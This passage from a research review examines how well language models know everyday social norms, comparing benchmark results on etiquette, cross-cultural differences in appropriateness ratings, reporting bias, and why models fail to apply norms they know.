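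To separate knowledge of change from basic knowledge of a country, Saha and colleagues filtered the ChronoCulture results. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations on which it did worst when the prompt gave no year. But if a model knew little about a topic, this filter would remove many of its worst results there and make the topic look easier.

Finally, many categories are small. Most categories in XL-SafetyBench have 150 requests each, but those requests cover only 30 customs, three from each country. Five requests about Turkish bread aren't five independent tests of how well models know food customs. Choi and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions about categories.

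Suppose, as a rough estimate, that recognition varies from custom to custom with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average for 30 customs would then have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points between two categories. The top five categories in XL-SafetyBench are less than six points apart, so their order means very little.

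### Does any ranking hold up?

The low score for symbolic taboos and gifts is the best-supported result. It is 19 points below the next category, all ten models share the weakness, and NormAd scores were also low on gifts. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from a lack of knowledge and how much from details, such as a number or a flower, being easy to miss in a long request.

These tests don't support a general ranking with etiquette and personal life at the bottom. Personal subjects rank above other subjects in ChronoCulture when attitudes have changed a lot, and near the top in MindVote, though by a small margin. These results don't refute the original claim either, because neither test measures advice or includes a comparable community category.

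The country or region often matters at least as much as the topic. In XL-SafetyBench, models noticed 69.5% of the problems in the American requests and 37.7% in the Indian ones, a wider gap than the one between laws and symbolic taboos. Language probably explains little of this gap. The Indian requests were in Hindi, and scores rose by only one to four points when the researchers switched to English for India and three other non-European countries. In ChronoCulture's World Values Survey data, models got 35% of the large changes right in Western countries and 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, a difference at least as large as the one between family and democracy.

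"Etiquette" is also too broad a category to predict how well a model will do. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 81% of the problems with food and hospitality but only 55% of those with symbolic taboos and gifts, and a dinner invitation could easily involve both.

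## Do models know one society's everyday norms as well as its members do?

A 2025 test compared how well models and people know everyday norms in the United States, and the leading models did better than nearly everyone. If models were generally weak on everyday norms, they should know a society's norms less well than its ordinary members do. Comparing models with people is helpful here because comparisons between topics are inconclusive.

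In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues used the American survey described earlier, in which people rated the appropriateness of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation from 0 to 9. Many of these are matters of etiquette, such as belching at a family dinner or talking on the phone on a date. Each model estimated Americans' average rating for each combination five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then calculated how far each model's estimates were, on average, from the survey's average ratings, and did the same for each participant's own ratings.

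| Model | Average error (points) | People beaten | People beaten, rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals, so the last column shows results with the models' estimates rounded. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people. Each person had rated only 50 combinations, so the researchers also compared people and models on the same items and found similar results.

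GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates followed the pattern of the survey slightly more closely, accounting for 91% of the variation in the survey averages, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. The two measures can give different results because a model might rank the behaviours perfectly by acceptability and still rate all of them a point too high.

### Why the scoring favours a model

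Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, points out that good performance on this test means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. The models were estimating that average, while the people gave their own views.

Suppose five people rate eating on a bus as 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 6.4, and the ratings differ from it by 1.9 points on average. A model that estimates 6.0 is 0.4 points off, which is closer than any of the five people, although each of them may know how most passengers feel about eating on a bus.

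We can roughly estimate the size of this advantage from the survey's figures. With about 40 ratings per combination, a standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a typical one would be about 1.6 points from the average. People who knew every average exactly but gave their own honest ratings could therefore still be off by about twice as much as GPT-5.

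Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is probably true of belching at dinner. But a man who happily takes calls at the table may know that most people hate it. His own rating would then differ from his estimate of other people's, and participants were asked only for their own.

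The same researchers addressed this objection in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). They compared six models with 320 people on the same 555 combinations, and this time they asked the people to estimate the average too. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, although averages are rarely at either end of the scale.

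So the mismatch between the tasks doesn't fully explain the models' advantage. But the follow-up supports only the claim that models estimate American norms better than the average American does, which is more modest than the first study's claim that they do so better than practically everyone.

The choice of the United States also matters, because English-language text covers it in great detail. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares four models with respondents in 90 societies. On average, a model beat between 46% and 82% of a society's own respondents, depending on the model. In the society where each model did worst, it beat only 2% to 17%.

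### Mistakes that models share

GPT-4.5's worst estimate was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.0 and Americans rated 7.7. It also rated reading in church far too low (2.7 against 6.4) and running at a football game too high (7.8 against 4.6). The survey took place in January 2023, so its results could have been in the models' training data, but errors this large suggest that GPT-4.5 had not memorised them.

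Some of these errors probably arise because the models and the people pictured different scenes, not because they disagreed about the norm. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church pictured hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service. "Reading in class" is similarly ambiguous, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 5.7 points too low on it, while GPT-5 was almost exactly right. Someone who asks whether she can read a novel during Mass has already said what she would be reading, so such errors may matter less in real conversations than in the test.

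All four models also shared some mistakes. They overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the cinema. The researchers think this may be because films and books often show it. The models underestimated the acceptability of mumbling there, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, even though mumbling in a cinema is more considerate than speaking at a normal volume. They also rated drinking water at a job interview 1.5 to 2.9 points more acceptable than Americans did.

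This overlap extended beyond the worst cases. Across all 555 combinations, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. Perhaps 0.1 of the average arises because every model is compared with the same survey averages, which are themselves slightly off. The rest means that the models tend to be wrong about the same combinations and in the same direction.

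Shared errors limit how much accuracy improves when several models' estimates are averaged. If *n* estimates have errors of similar size, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With *r* at 0.49, averaging four models would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, whereas it would halve the error if the models' errors were unrelated. Adding more models with the same correlation could not reduce the error by more than 30%.

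The follow-up found this pattern in practice. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, but averaging people's estimates helped a great deal, because different people's errors were largely unrelated. Combining people and models worked best. For example, if a model's estimate and a small group's estimate were each typically off by 0.9 points, with unrelated errors, their average would typically be off by only 0.64.

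However, mixing people and models doesn't automatically help. Abels and Lenaerts studied mixed groups on a different task in *Wisdom from Diversity*, as a way to reduce bias. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.611 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.652. When the researchers averaged everyone's answers, the mixed groups did better than people alone but worse than models alone. Mixed groups beat strong groups of models only when the researchers chose the models by their scores on a general knowledge test.

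This suggests that checking a chatbot's answer about manners against a second chatbot is less informative than it might seem, and that asking a few friends may be more useful than one would expect from each friend's accuracy alone.

### Most models below the human median

One study seems to contradict these results. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared 35 models with 2,046 Americans and found that 25 of the models scored lower on common sense than the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third.

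For each of 4,407 statements, the researchers asked whether the respondent agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The first answer counts as correct if it matches the majority view of the people who rated the statement, and the second if it predicts that view. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two success rates. Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and predicts its view on 45 scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%.

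This measure differs from the one in the appropriateness studies in at least three ways. First, most of the statements have little to do with norms. The researchers took them from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two AI datasets and suggestions by online participants. They include "A grain of sand is very small" and "Plants cannot survive without light", but also "Treat others how you want them to treat you."

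A model also has to share the majority's opinion. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it got credit for its prediction but not for its own opinion. Someone who wants to know what her colleagues will think of her needs only the prediction. Having to share the majority's opinion probably explains only part of the low ranking, because most models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time.

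The yes/no format probably matters more. It largely removes the advantage that models had in estimating averages. Of the 21 people who rated the saying about success, 12 agreed with it. All 12 get full marks for matching the majority, and a model that correctly estimates the split at 57 to 43 can score no higher. On a ten-point scale, the same accuracy would put the model ahead of almost everyone.

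With so few raters per statement, chance can decide which side has the majority. If 55% of Americans agree with a statement, a random group of 23 will have a majority against it almost a third of the time. Chance also affects the comparison between people and models, because each person rated only 50 statements and could easily score five or six points higher or lower on a different 50. This pulls a model's ranking towards the middle, whether it is better or worse than most people.

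None of this fully explains away the result. Nguyen and colleagues also found that almost all the models scored lower on statements about the social world than they did overall, and higher on statements about the physical world. That fits the idea that social knowledge is harder for models, but people also agree less about social matters, so anyone would find it harder to match the majority view on them.

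Most of the models date from before 2025, and newer ones may not have closed the gap. Scores on this test had no clear relationship with how much users liked a model in side-by-side comparisons. GPT-4 scored about the same as Flan-T5-XXL, a much older design probably trained on far less text.

The study also examines whether models know how far people agree, which the appropriateness studies leave open. The researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as an estimate of the share of people who would say yes. They then scored how widely shared each statement was among people and in the model's simulated population. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.43 for any model, and only 0.13 for GPT-4o. The correlation between scores from two random halves of the human participants was 0.60. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if nearly everyone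 held the same opinion.

For advice on manners, missing how much people disagree could be a more serious weakness than a small error in the average rating. Suppose half the guests at a dinner think it's rude to bring an uninvited partner and half don't mind at all. A model that presents either view as the rule could get the person asking for advice into trouble, even if it estimates the average rating very well.

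### Which other gaps have closed?

Models caught up with people on some tests of social knowledge several years ago. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on *SOCIAL*, a set of 12,383 multiple-choice questions based on material from IXL, an online learning platform that follows the American school curriculum. The best of the older models answered 67.5% correctly, averaged over the two subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 89.4%, with 91.9% in social studies, and the researchers raised that to 93.6% by letting it search Wikipedia, use a calculator and reason step by step.

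The score used for human performance was 90, the mark above which IXL considers a pupil to have mastered a skill. IXL's scale also takes progress into account, so 90 isn't the accuracy of an average child. But even in 2024, models had little room left to improve in social studies.

Despite the title, little of the test is about etiquette. In one question, the test-taker must pick which of four rules is a law, and the answer is that you must stop at a red light. The social studies questions also cover history, geography and economics, and about four-fifths of the test is language arts, including how to tell a fact from an opinion. If anything, a high social studies score shows knowledge of public institutions, which are closer to community topics than to personal life.

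Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or mean, are more relevant to personal questions. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding irony, hints and stories about puzzling behaviour, and about as well at tracking false beliefs. It did worse than people only on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it.

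That exception is relevant to etiquette, because avoiding faux pas is a large part of it. Knowing a rule such as "Don't criticise the curtains" isn't enough, since the speaker also has to realise that the host has just chosen them. But GPT-4 is long out of date, so its result doesn't show that current models have the same difficulty.

The same summary describes a study in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the tests' original validation studies, not from the experiment that tested the models. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* covers a 2024 test in which participants chose between possible responses to a social situation. Some chatbots did better than people on average, and when they missed the best response, they most often picked the second best.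 Following the second-best suggestion would often do no harm in real life.

Newer results are less one-sided. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four social tasks. The models had to follow nested beliefs (where does Sophia think Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is?), work out what a speaker really meant, judge customs in situations from NormAd, and read social cues in questions adapted from SocialIQA. On average, they beat random guessing by 161% on beliefs but by only 44% on customs.

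Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that these abilities have developed unevenly, but it could come largely from the number of possible answers. A score 44% better than chance is 72% correct with two options and 48% with three. A score 161% better than chance is 87% correct with three options but only 52% with five. The percentages therefore don't show that models are worse at customs than at beliefs. The customs also come from many countries, so the task doesn't measure knowledge of any one society.

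The researchers gave a shorter version, with 153 questions, to 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. The highest model score was above the average of all three groups on nine of 13 abilities. The median model beat people on only one ability, recognising whether it was being tested or in real use, so a typical model from this set had no advantage on the four social tasks. Small differences mean little because there were only about a dozen questions per ability.

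Most of these tests give the model a fixed set of answers. Researchers at Aarhus University (2026) instead studied open-ended conversations about social dilemmas. Agreement varied with the type of dilemma and was higher for conflicts with neighbours and shared living arrangements. Both subjects are personal, so this result doesn't fit well with the idea that models generally do poorly on questions about personal life.

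## Do models know how everyday norms differ between societies?

Everyday norms are much the same in most societies. Laughing out loud is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral almost anywhere, so a model could estimate a country's norms fairly well without any training data about that country. A model could therefore estimate American norms more accurately than most Americans do and still be poor at predicting how those norms differ from Japanese ones.

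The best data on how everyday norms differ between societies come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in ten situations. The behaviours include eating, singing, arguing and kissing someone on the mouth, and the situations include a funeral, a job interview, a library and a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, and a society's average for one combination is typically based on 54 ratings. The study found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies.

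In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling compared these averages with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each estimate is the average of five answers from one model.

### The size of the differences and their order

A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which of them are stricter, and the researchers measured these two errors separately. For one combination of a behavior and a setting, such as singing on a bus, let *h* be a society's average rating in the survey and *m* the model's estimate of it, and let h̄ and m̄ be the averages of these values across all societies. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary between societies.

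- Compression = SD(*m*) / SD(*h*)
- Cross-cultural correlation = Σ(*m* − m̄)(*h* − h̄) / √[Σ(*m* − m̄)² × Σ(*h* − h̄)²]

A compression below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. The correlation is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to rank societies in reverse order. The researchers calculated both measures for each of the 150 combinations, then averaged each measure across them.

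Suppose three invented societies, Arvia, Belta and Corun, rate singing on a bus, and three models estimate the ratings:

| | Arvia | Belta | Corun | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model A | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Model C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model A ranks the three societies correctly but understates the differences between them by 60%. Model B gets the overall size of the differences right but the order wrong, ranking Arvia, the strictest society, as the most relaxed. Model C scores perfectly on both order and overall size of differences even though each of its estimates is one point too high, so neither measure can replace the average error.

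### Barely better than ignoring the society

The real models had both problems. The table's last column shows how closely each model's estimates followed the survey across the 150 combinations within each society, averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
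| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

In all four models' ratings, societies differed less than half as much as they do in the survey. The ratings also only weakly reflected which societies are stricter, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a model comparing two random societies would pick the stricter one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

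Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of this. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, compression was between 0.47 and 0.54. A further correction for inconsistency in the models' own answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. The survey's use of convenience samples is a more serious worry, as students made up 70% of the average society's respondents. But the samples' answers about belief in God, personal freedom and gender equality matched nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, and comparing its estimates with the students' ratings, raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

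Compression and correlation determine how much more accurate a model's estimates are when it takes the society into account. Suppose the estimates are right on average across societies, and set the squared error of giving every society that average to 1. The squared error of the model's separate estimates is then 1 + *k*² − 2*kr*, where *k* is the compression and *r* the correlation. This is 1 + 0.47² − 2 × 0.47 × 0.33 ≈ 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. By this rough calculation, which uses averages over all the combinations, Gemini's squared error was only 9% smaller than if it had ignored the society, and Claude's was no smaller.

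Stretching the estimates to their full size (*k* = 1) would raise the squared error to 1.34 for Gemini and 1.54 for Claude. The error is smallest when *k* equals *r*, so with correlations this weak, the estimated differences should be even smaller than they were. Compression therefore isn't necessarily a fault. The weak correlation is the bigger problem, and stretching all the estimates by the same factor can't change it.

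### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The averages combine very different results for individual behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other three models had higher and lower correlations for much the same behaviours.

To see what the easy behaviours have in common, the researchers used another survey question, which asked what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would see as its main problem: that it is vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. (Participants could also choose "other" or say that nobody would disapprove.) Of those who named one of the three problems, 55% chose "vulgar" for kissing, 46% each for flirting and cursing, and 8% for reading a newspaper. GPT-5 did better on the more vulgar behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues then preregistered this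 pattern as a prediction, putting it on public record before they collected data from the other three models.

The prediction held for all three. After adjusting for how much societies differ on each combination, the correlation between vulgarity and the models' accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.54. The correlation was close to zero for inconsiderate behaviour (−0.12 to 0.14) and weakly negative for behaviour that lacks sense (−0.27 to −0.18).

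The 150 combinations amount to something closer to 15 data points, because vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour. People find kissing vulgar both at a funeral and in a library, for example. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for GPT-5.4 ran from 0.08 to 0.65. The link doesn't depend on any one behaviour, though. For GPT-5, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 whichever of the 15 behaviours they left out.

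### Do models know richer countries better?

Models appear at first sight to know how everyday norms differ between societies, but their errors were smaller in more developed ones. Each model's average error in a society had a correlation of −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. These errors exclude any general tendency of the model to rate that society too high or too low.

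Much of the models' better performance on more developed societies may have little to do with knowledge of particular countries. These societies' norms tend to be closer to the average of all the others, so even a model that gave every society the same estimates would do better there. People in these societies also distinguish more sharply between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour. This brings their ratings closer to the models', which spread 33% to 58% more widely within a society than the survey's. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, the link with development shrank from −0.75 to −0.14 for GPT-5 and vanished for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, development and the sharpness of a society's distinctions are so closely correlated (0.71) that the analysis can't fully separate them.

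The cause makes no difference to the quality of the answer someone gets when asking about norms in a poorer country, but it weakens the case for blaming a shortage of text about such countries.

### Asking in the local language

The survey's participants answered in their own languages, while the models worked in English. If a model learned Turkish norms mainly from Turkish text, asking it in Turkish might bring out more of what it learned. The researchers tried asking in local languages for 30 combinations in 16 societies.

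It helped modestly. The cross-cultural correlation rose by between 0.04 and 0.12, and the average error fell by between 0.02 and 0.11 points on the five-point range. The differences between societies, which had been too small, also grew, making up 22% to 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model.

Larger differences between countries aren't always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's compression rose the most, from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A second experiment suggests why. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, and more than half of Claude's extra spread also appeared when the questions about all four countries were in the same language. Some of the increase therefore came from how Claude uses the rating scale outside English, not from what it knows about particular countries. The added differences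 matched the survey better in only two of the four models.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two, whether the question was in English or Arabic. Arabic doesn't indicate which Arab country a question concerns, so the model must already have learned how the two differ.

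### Are ordinary norms too obvious to write down?

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that models do better on vulgar behaviour because people discuss it more explicitly. For example, guidebooks warn couples about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about whether attitudes to reading a newspaper on the bus differ between Latvia and Portugal.

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a paper on extracting knowledge from text, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" almost five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They explained this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, people say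 "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". Listeners already know everyday norms, so on this account people should seldom state them.

But people's writing can still reveal what they leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses usually do. Similarly, "He took a call during the eulogy and his aunt hasn't spoken to him since" implies that taking calls at funerals is rude, without stating the rule. Larger models may also be better at learning from such hints. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models' errors about the typical colours of objects correlated with reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large models could overcome some forms of this bias.

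The simple form of the explanation, that ordinary norms are missing from text altogether, is therefore wrong. If it were right, models couldn't estimate these norms as well as they do for Americans, or follow the pattern within each society as closely as they do here.

A narrower effect of reporting bias is more plausible. It could leave models with a good picture of norms in general but a poor one of how they differ between societies. The story about the aunt shows what one family expects at a funeral, but not whether families elsewhere expect the same. To learn that, a model needs either text by a writer who has noticed the contrast or enough text from each society to work it out. Writers notice contrasts that embarrass or shock them, so they would mention differences in kissing more often than differences in newspapers.

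The estimates of change over time offer weak support. In 26 societies, the researchers could compare the new survey with one from 2000 to 2003. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated changes had a correlation of about 0.23 with the measured ones, but this fell to about zero without the ten combinations involving headphones. Many people must have noticed headphones spreading, but according to the survey report, crying gained slightly more acceptance than listening to headphones, and these two models' estimates evidently reflected little of that. GPT-5.4's estimates were unrelated to the measured changes with or without headphones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was still 0.35 without them, so its estimates also reflected some less conspicuous changes.

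Religiosity could also explain the vulgarity result, regardless of how much people write about kissing. The survey researchers measured how far each society puts care and freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that put care and freedom first are less religious and more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour and less so about inconsiderate behaviour. A model could therefore rank societies on kissing fairly well from their religiosity alone, but this would help less with arguing or talking.

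Looking at the exceptions could separate the explanations. Models that have read about kissing norms in particular should recognise a religious society that is relaxed about kissing, while models that infer the norms from religion should get that society wrong. Eriksson and colleagues don't report such a test.

The vulgarity ratings don't measure how much text exists about each behaviour, so the link between vulgarity and explicit discussion remains an assumption. In XL-SafetyBench, models scored higher on codified rules than on gift taboos, which fits the same explanation, but that result doesn't include a measure of text either. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) checked training text directly for food and clothing in 110 cultures, using OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text is public. The more often a culture appeared in that text, the more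 often the model named foods and clothes it had memorised in connection with that culture. For some rare cultures, it named no memorised items. A similar count for talking, eating and kissing would be much better evidence than the vulgarity ratings.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong question?

Eriksson and colleagues caution that their results don't show why the models understate differences between societies. The models may have learned little about individual societies, the prompt may not bring out everything they have learned, or they may have trouble turning it into numbers.

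Trouble with numbers can't be the whole explanation. The models exaggerate differences between behaviours within a society, so they don't shrink every difference. And a model that ranked societies correctly but consistently understated the gaps between them would still have a high correlation.

The wording of the question is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, without mentioning survey respondents, and using a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 across these versions and the original. Studies of other surveys show that bigger changes to a prompt can have a large effect, though most used small models and all concern attitudes, values or personality rather than everyday conduct.

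In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the prompt gave only age and gender, the simulated averages for a typical question were uncorrelated with the real ones across countries (−0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. On some questions the models ranked countries in reverse, because the prompt gave a range of numbers without saying what each end meant. Labelling the ends in words fixed this. Eriksson and colleagues labelled both ends of their scale, so this mistake probably doesn't explain their low correlations.

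Wang's 0.52 is well above the figures for everyday norms, although the models were much weaker. Many of the questions were about public matters such as trust in institutions and immigration, and newspapers often report how countries differ on these. This is one of the few results that fit the idea that models know more about societies' public life than about their everyday manners. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang's survey covers different countries and has much less sampling error. The figure is also less impressive because averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, ranked the countries about as well.

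Whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between countries can depend on the prompt. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) used four open models to simulate respondents to a values survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only where the respondent was born and lives, the simulated differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. When it described each respondent's personality, beliefs and lifestyle in detail, they were only 14% to 59%.

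These percentages aren't directly comparable with compression, because Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers. If every simulated German chose 7 on a ten-point scale and every simulated Kenyan chose 6, the two countries would count as completely different, even though their averages differed by only one point. The detailed descriptions also came from the same mix for every country, which would make countries look alike whatever the model knew. Still, the same model could understate or exaggerate differences depending on how the researchers set up the task.

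Models often exaggerate differences between groups when they play individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found this in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models answered on behalf of a country, their answers fell short of that country's real position on a map of cultural values, which looks more like compression than exaggeration.

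Training after the initial training on text may also play a part. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed a Llama model through the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before these stages, the model's simulated answers within a country varied 22% more than real people's. After the first stage, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, they varied 41% less. The study measured variation within countries, not differences between them, but it shows that a model can lose variety without any change in its initial training text.

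### Looking inside the models

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, examined and altered the internal calculations of three open models to see whether the models' wrong answers come from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it. They used the Cultural Atlas, the source of the NormAd questions, to create 9,261 situations in 75 countries. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should put it aside to open later.

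The researchers varied the information in the prompt about the country and its norms. Two other models judged whether the advice agreed with the Cultural Atlas, and their judgements matched human ones about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers judged to agree with the Atlas.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
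| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When a question named no country, the models' advice fitted English-speaking countries better than others by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut this gap to between seven and nine points. Arif and colleagues also recorded the model's internal state just before the answer began. Naming the United States changed that state less than naming any other country, so the models were in effect already answering as if for the United States when the question named no country.

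Eriksson and colleagues saw a similar default in the larger models. When they left out the society's name, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

The false norms produced the clearest evidence of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. When a model was told that Indonesians open presents at once, it usually advised the host to do so, even if it had given the right advice when told only the country. Llama and Gemma answered correctly only 25.5% and 17.6% of the time on situations they had got right from the country alone. When the researchers blocked the parts of the calculation through which the words of the false norm could affect the answer,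 accuracy on these situations rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, so the models had retained the right norm. On situations the models had got wrong from the country alone, accuracy after the same intervention was 13.9% and 25.8%, presumably because there was little knowledge to recover.

The models' advice depended more on how the prompt presented a false norm than on whether they had learned the correct one. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, the three models gave the right advice only 5% to 7.5% of the time. When the user expressed slight doubt, the rate rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. People who are unsure about a custom will therefore get better advice if they say so.

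The prompts in the 90-society study didn't contain a false norm, so a false norm can't explain the compression found there. In a more relevant experiment, Arif and colleagues trained the models on about 6,000 good answers to questions that named only the country. Agreement with the Cultural Atlas rose by 5 to 12 points for countries in the training set and by 4 to 8 points for eight countries left out of it. The models can't have learned those eight countries' norms from the examples, so part of the gain must have come from making better use of what they already knew.

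Even after training, no model exceeded 79% when given only the country, and Arif and colleagues conclude that models are still limited by what they know. Larger models may well know more. But every norm in this test comes from a published guide, and guides may leave out norms such as those about talking on a bus.

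## Why do models fail to use norms they know?

Even fairly small models usually gave good advice when Arif and colleagues put the right norm in the prompt. Users rarely supply the norm themselves, often because they don't know it exists. Personal questions may therefore be hard because a model has to recognize that a norm matters, even if it could recall the norm when asked.

### From a request to good advice

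Suppose someone writes, "My girlfriend's grandmother in Lyon turns 80 on Saturday. Please write to a local florist and order a big bunch of chrysanthemums." In France, these flowers symbolise death. To help properly, a model has to do five things:

1. Infer the culture. Lyon makes this easy, but a request that mentioned only the grandmother's name would be harder.
2. Notice that a norm may apply, although the user wants an email and hasn't asked whether the flowers are suitable.
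3. Recall what chrysanthemums mean in France.
4. Weigh the norm against the request. The grandmother may love chrysanthemums, but a warning costs the user very little.
5. Put the norm into the answer, for example by suggesting other flowers and explaining why.

These are parts of the task, and a model's internal calculations don't necessarily follow the same order. Noticing and recall also overlap, because someone who has never heard of the custom won't see a problem with chrysanthemums.

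Small failure rates add up across the steps. If a model completed each step correctly 90% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, it would complete all five correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It could do well on a separate test of each step and still give poor advice in about 41% of cases.

### Errors that remain when the model has the rule

NormAd helps separate failures of recall from other failures because it varies only how much help the model gets with the same situation. Given only the country, the best models that Rao and colleagues tested in 2024 judged 51% to 56% of situations correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Providing an abstract value raised this to between 59% and 63%. When given the rule itself, GPT-4 reached 87.6% and Mistral-7B 81.8%. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, since GPT-4 models had written and filtered the situations.

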